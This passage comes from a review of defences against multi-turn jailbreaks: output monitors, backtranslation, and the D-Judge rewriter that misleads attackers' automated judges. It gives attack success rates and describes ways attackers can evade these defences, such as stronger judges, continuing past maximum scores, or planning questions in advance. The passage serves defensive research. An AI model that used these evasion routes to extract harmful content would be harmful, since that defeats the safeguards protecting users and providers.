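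The effect on harmless requests is unclear because the paper's results conflict. The evaluation used XSTest, which pairs safe prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. One table shows Zephyr's rate of mistaken refusals falling from 0.283 to 0.231, but the text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. Conversation scores barely changed. With the continued conversations included, the method used about 20% more tokens than training on the last turn alone.

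To test the effect of variety directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on equal numbers of conversations covering the same harmful requests. One copy's conversations would repeat a few attack strategies, while the other's would use many. The researchers would then test both copies on an attack that neither set contained, and on harmless questions similar to the attacker's early turns. None of these three papers makes that comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the protection comes from varied training data.

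### Checking the reply before it goes out

An output check examines the victim's reply and can block it before the user sees it. It can test whether the reply fulfils a suspected request or whether the content itself is harmful, and the two approaches fail in different ways.

Like a judge that checks responses against the target request, a monitor that checks them against a suspected request can miss off-target leaks, including the harmful alternatives in para-jailbreaking. If the monitor infers the wrong request, it might even miss a full answer to the real one.

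A check on a response's content can catch off-target leaks without guessing what the reader wants. But if it flags any mention of burning a will, it will also block a harmless answer about inheritance law. A very strict check could undo the benefit of safe completion by blocking general information that the victim model's policy allows.

Ren and colleagues' comparison with human raters shows how far such checks can differ. They judged replies to ActorBreaker in several ways, with ten people voting on each case. The figures are the shares of attacks counted as successful:

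| Victim | People | GPT-4o as judge | Llama Guard 2 | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 74% | 58% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 82% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 74% | 56% | 96% |

Llama Guard 2 missed many replies that people considered harmful, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged many that they considered safe, including at least 26 in every 100 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing a content check therefore means choosing between different kinds of error. Every reply came from an attack, so the figures don't show how often either tool would interfere with ordinary conversations. Newer classifiers may perform better.

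Backtranslation, another defence, infers the request from the victim's reply rather than from the attacker's messages. It reconstructs a question that the reply would answer and checks whether the victim refuses that question when asked directly. In principle, this could catch some off-target leaks, since a reply about the invented brother might lead back to a question that the publisher's assistant would refuse. In Gong and colleagues' test, it reduced average attack success from 58.3% to 44.6%, which was better than most of the other defences, but most of the successful attacks still worked.

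### Misleading the attacker's judge

D-Judge, Gong and colleagues' own defence, exploits attackers' dependence on an automated judge to measure their progress. It rewrites each reply to look more harmful to such a judge while preserving the reply's meaning. A separate language model compares the two versions and accepts the rewrite only if each implies the other. If the check fails, D-Judge tries again, up to five times.

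In the novel example, the assistant might say that the last chapter has a melancholy mood. D-Judge could phrase this so forcefully that the attacker's judge mistakes it for the ending. The attacker then stops too early, or builds its next question on a reply that hasn't brought it any closer to the ending.

To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues collected groups of replies with the same meaning but different ratings from Llama Guard. They first trained a small language model to turn the lower-rated versions into higher-rated ones, then used preference training to strengthen this tendency. The rewriter learns which of two phrasings looks more harmful rather than how to reach a particular score, so it doesn't need to know which judge an attacker uses.

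These are the success rates against GPT-4o on 159 HarmBench requests, alongside those for Qwen3Guard, the most effective of the existing defences on average:

| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 6.3% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
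| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 8.6% |

The researchers scored the original reply at the point where each attack stopped. Scoring the rewritten reply would have inflated the success rate, because the rewrite was designed to fool judges. Their measure therefore shows whether D-Judge stopped the attacker from getting a harmful answer out of the victim.

D-Judge works partly because attacks stop too soon. When X-Teaming continued after its judge gave the maximum score, its success rate against D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still less than half its undefended rate. Telling X-Teaming's judge that the replies might be rewritten made almost no difference, but changing the judge model did. With a four-point scoring scale, D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the attack's judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 was. Attackers with better judges may therefore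 recover much of their success.

D-Judge is even less of an obstacle to an attacker who doesn't rely on scores. A person who reads the replies, for example, can see that a melancholy mood isn't an ending. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to work against questions prepared in advance on another model. SEMA, which plans all its questions in advance, could therefore avoid much of the disruption. ActorBreaker normally plans its questions in advance too, but this test gave all five attacks the same score-guided procedure, so its 2.5% result may not apply to the original version.

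D-Judge preserves meaning, so it doesn't remove harmful content. If the victim reveals the invented brother, the reader still receives that fact, perhaps in clearer words. A product would need a separate check to block it, ideally one that runs on the original reply before D-Judge changes how harmful it looks. Outside testers who score only the rewritten replies may report many successes that the attacker never had.

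D-Judge also rewrites replies to ordinary users. It lowered GPT-4's score on a conversation test from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, although the automated judge that gave those scores may itself have been misled. An instruction-following test that doesn't rely on such a judge showed almost no change. The rewriter is instructed to favour direct language and drop warnings and hedges. The check on meaning should catch important omissions, but losing even a small qualification could make a medical answer worse.

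The rewriting would also add about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token reply. This estimate uses Gong and colleagues' measurements of 5.4 milliseconds per token and an average of 1.5 attempts per reply in normal use.
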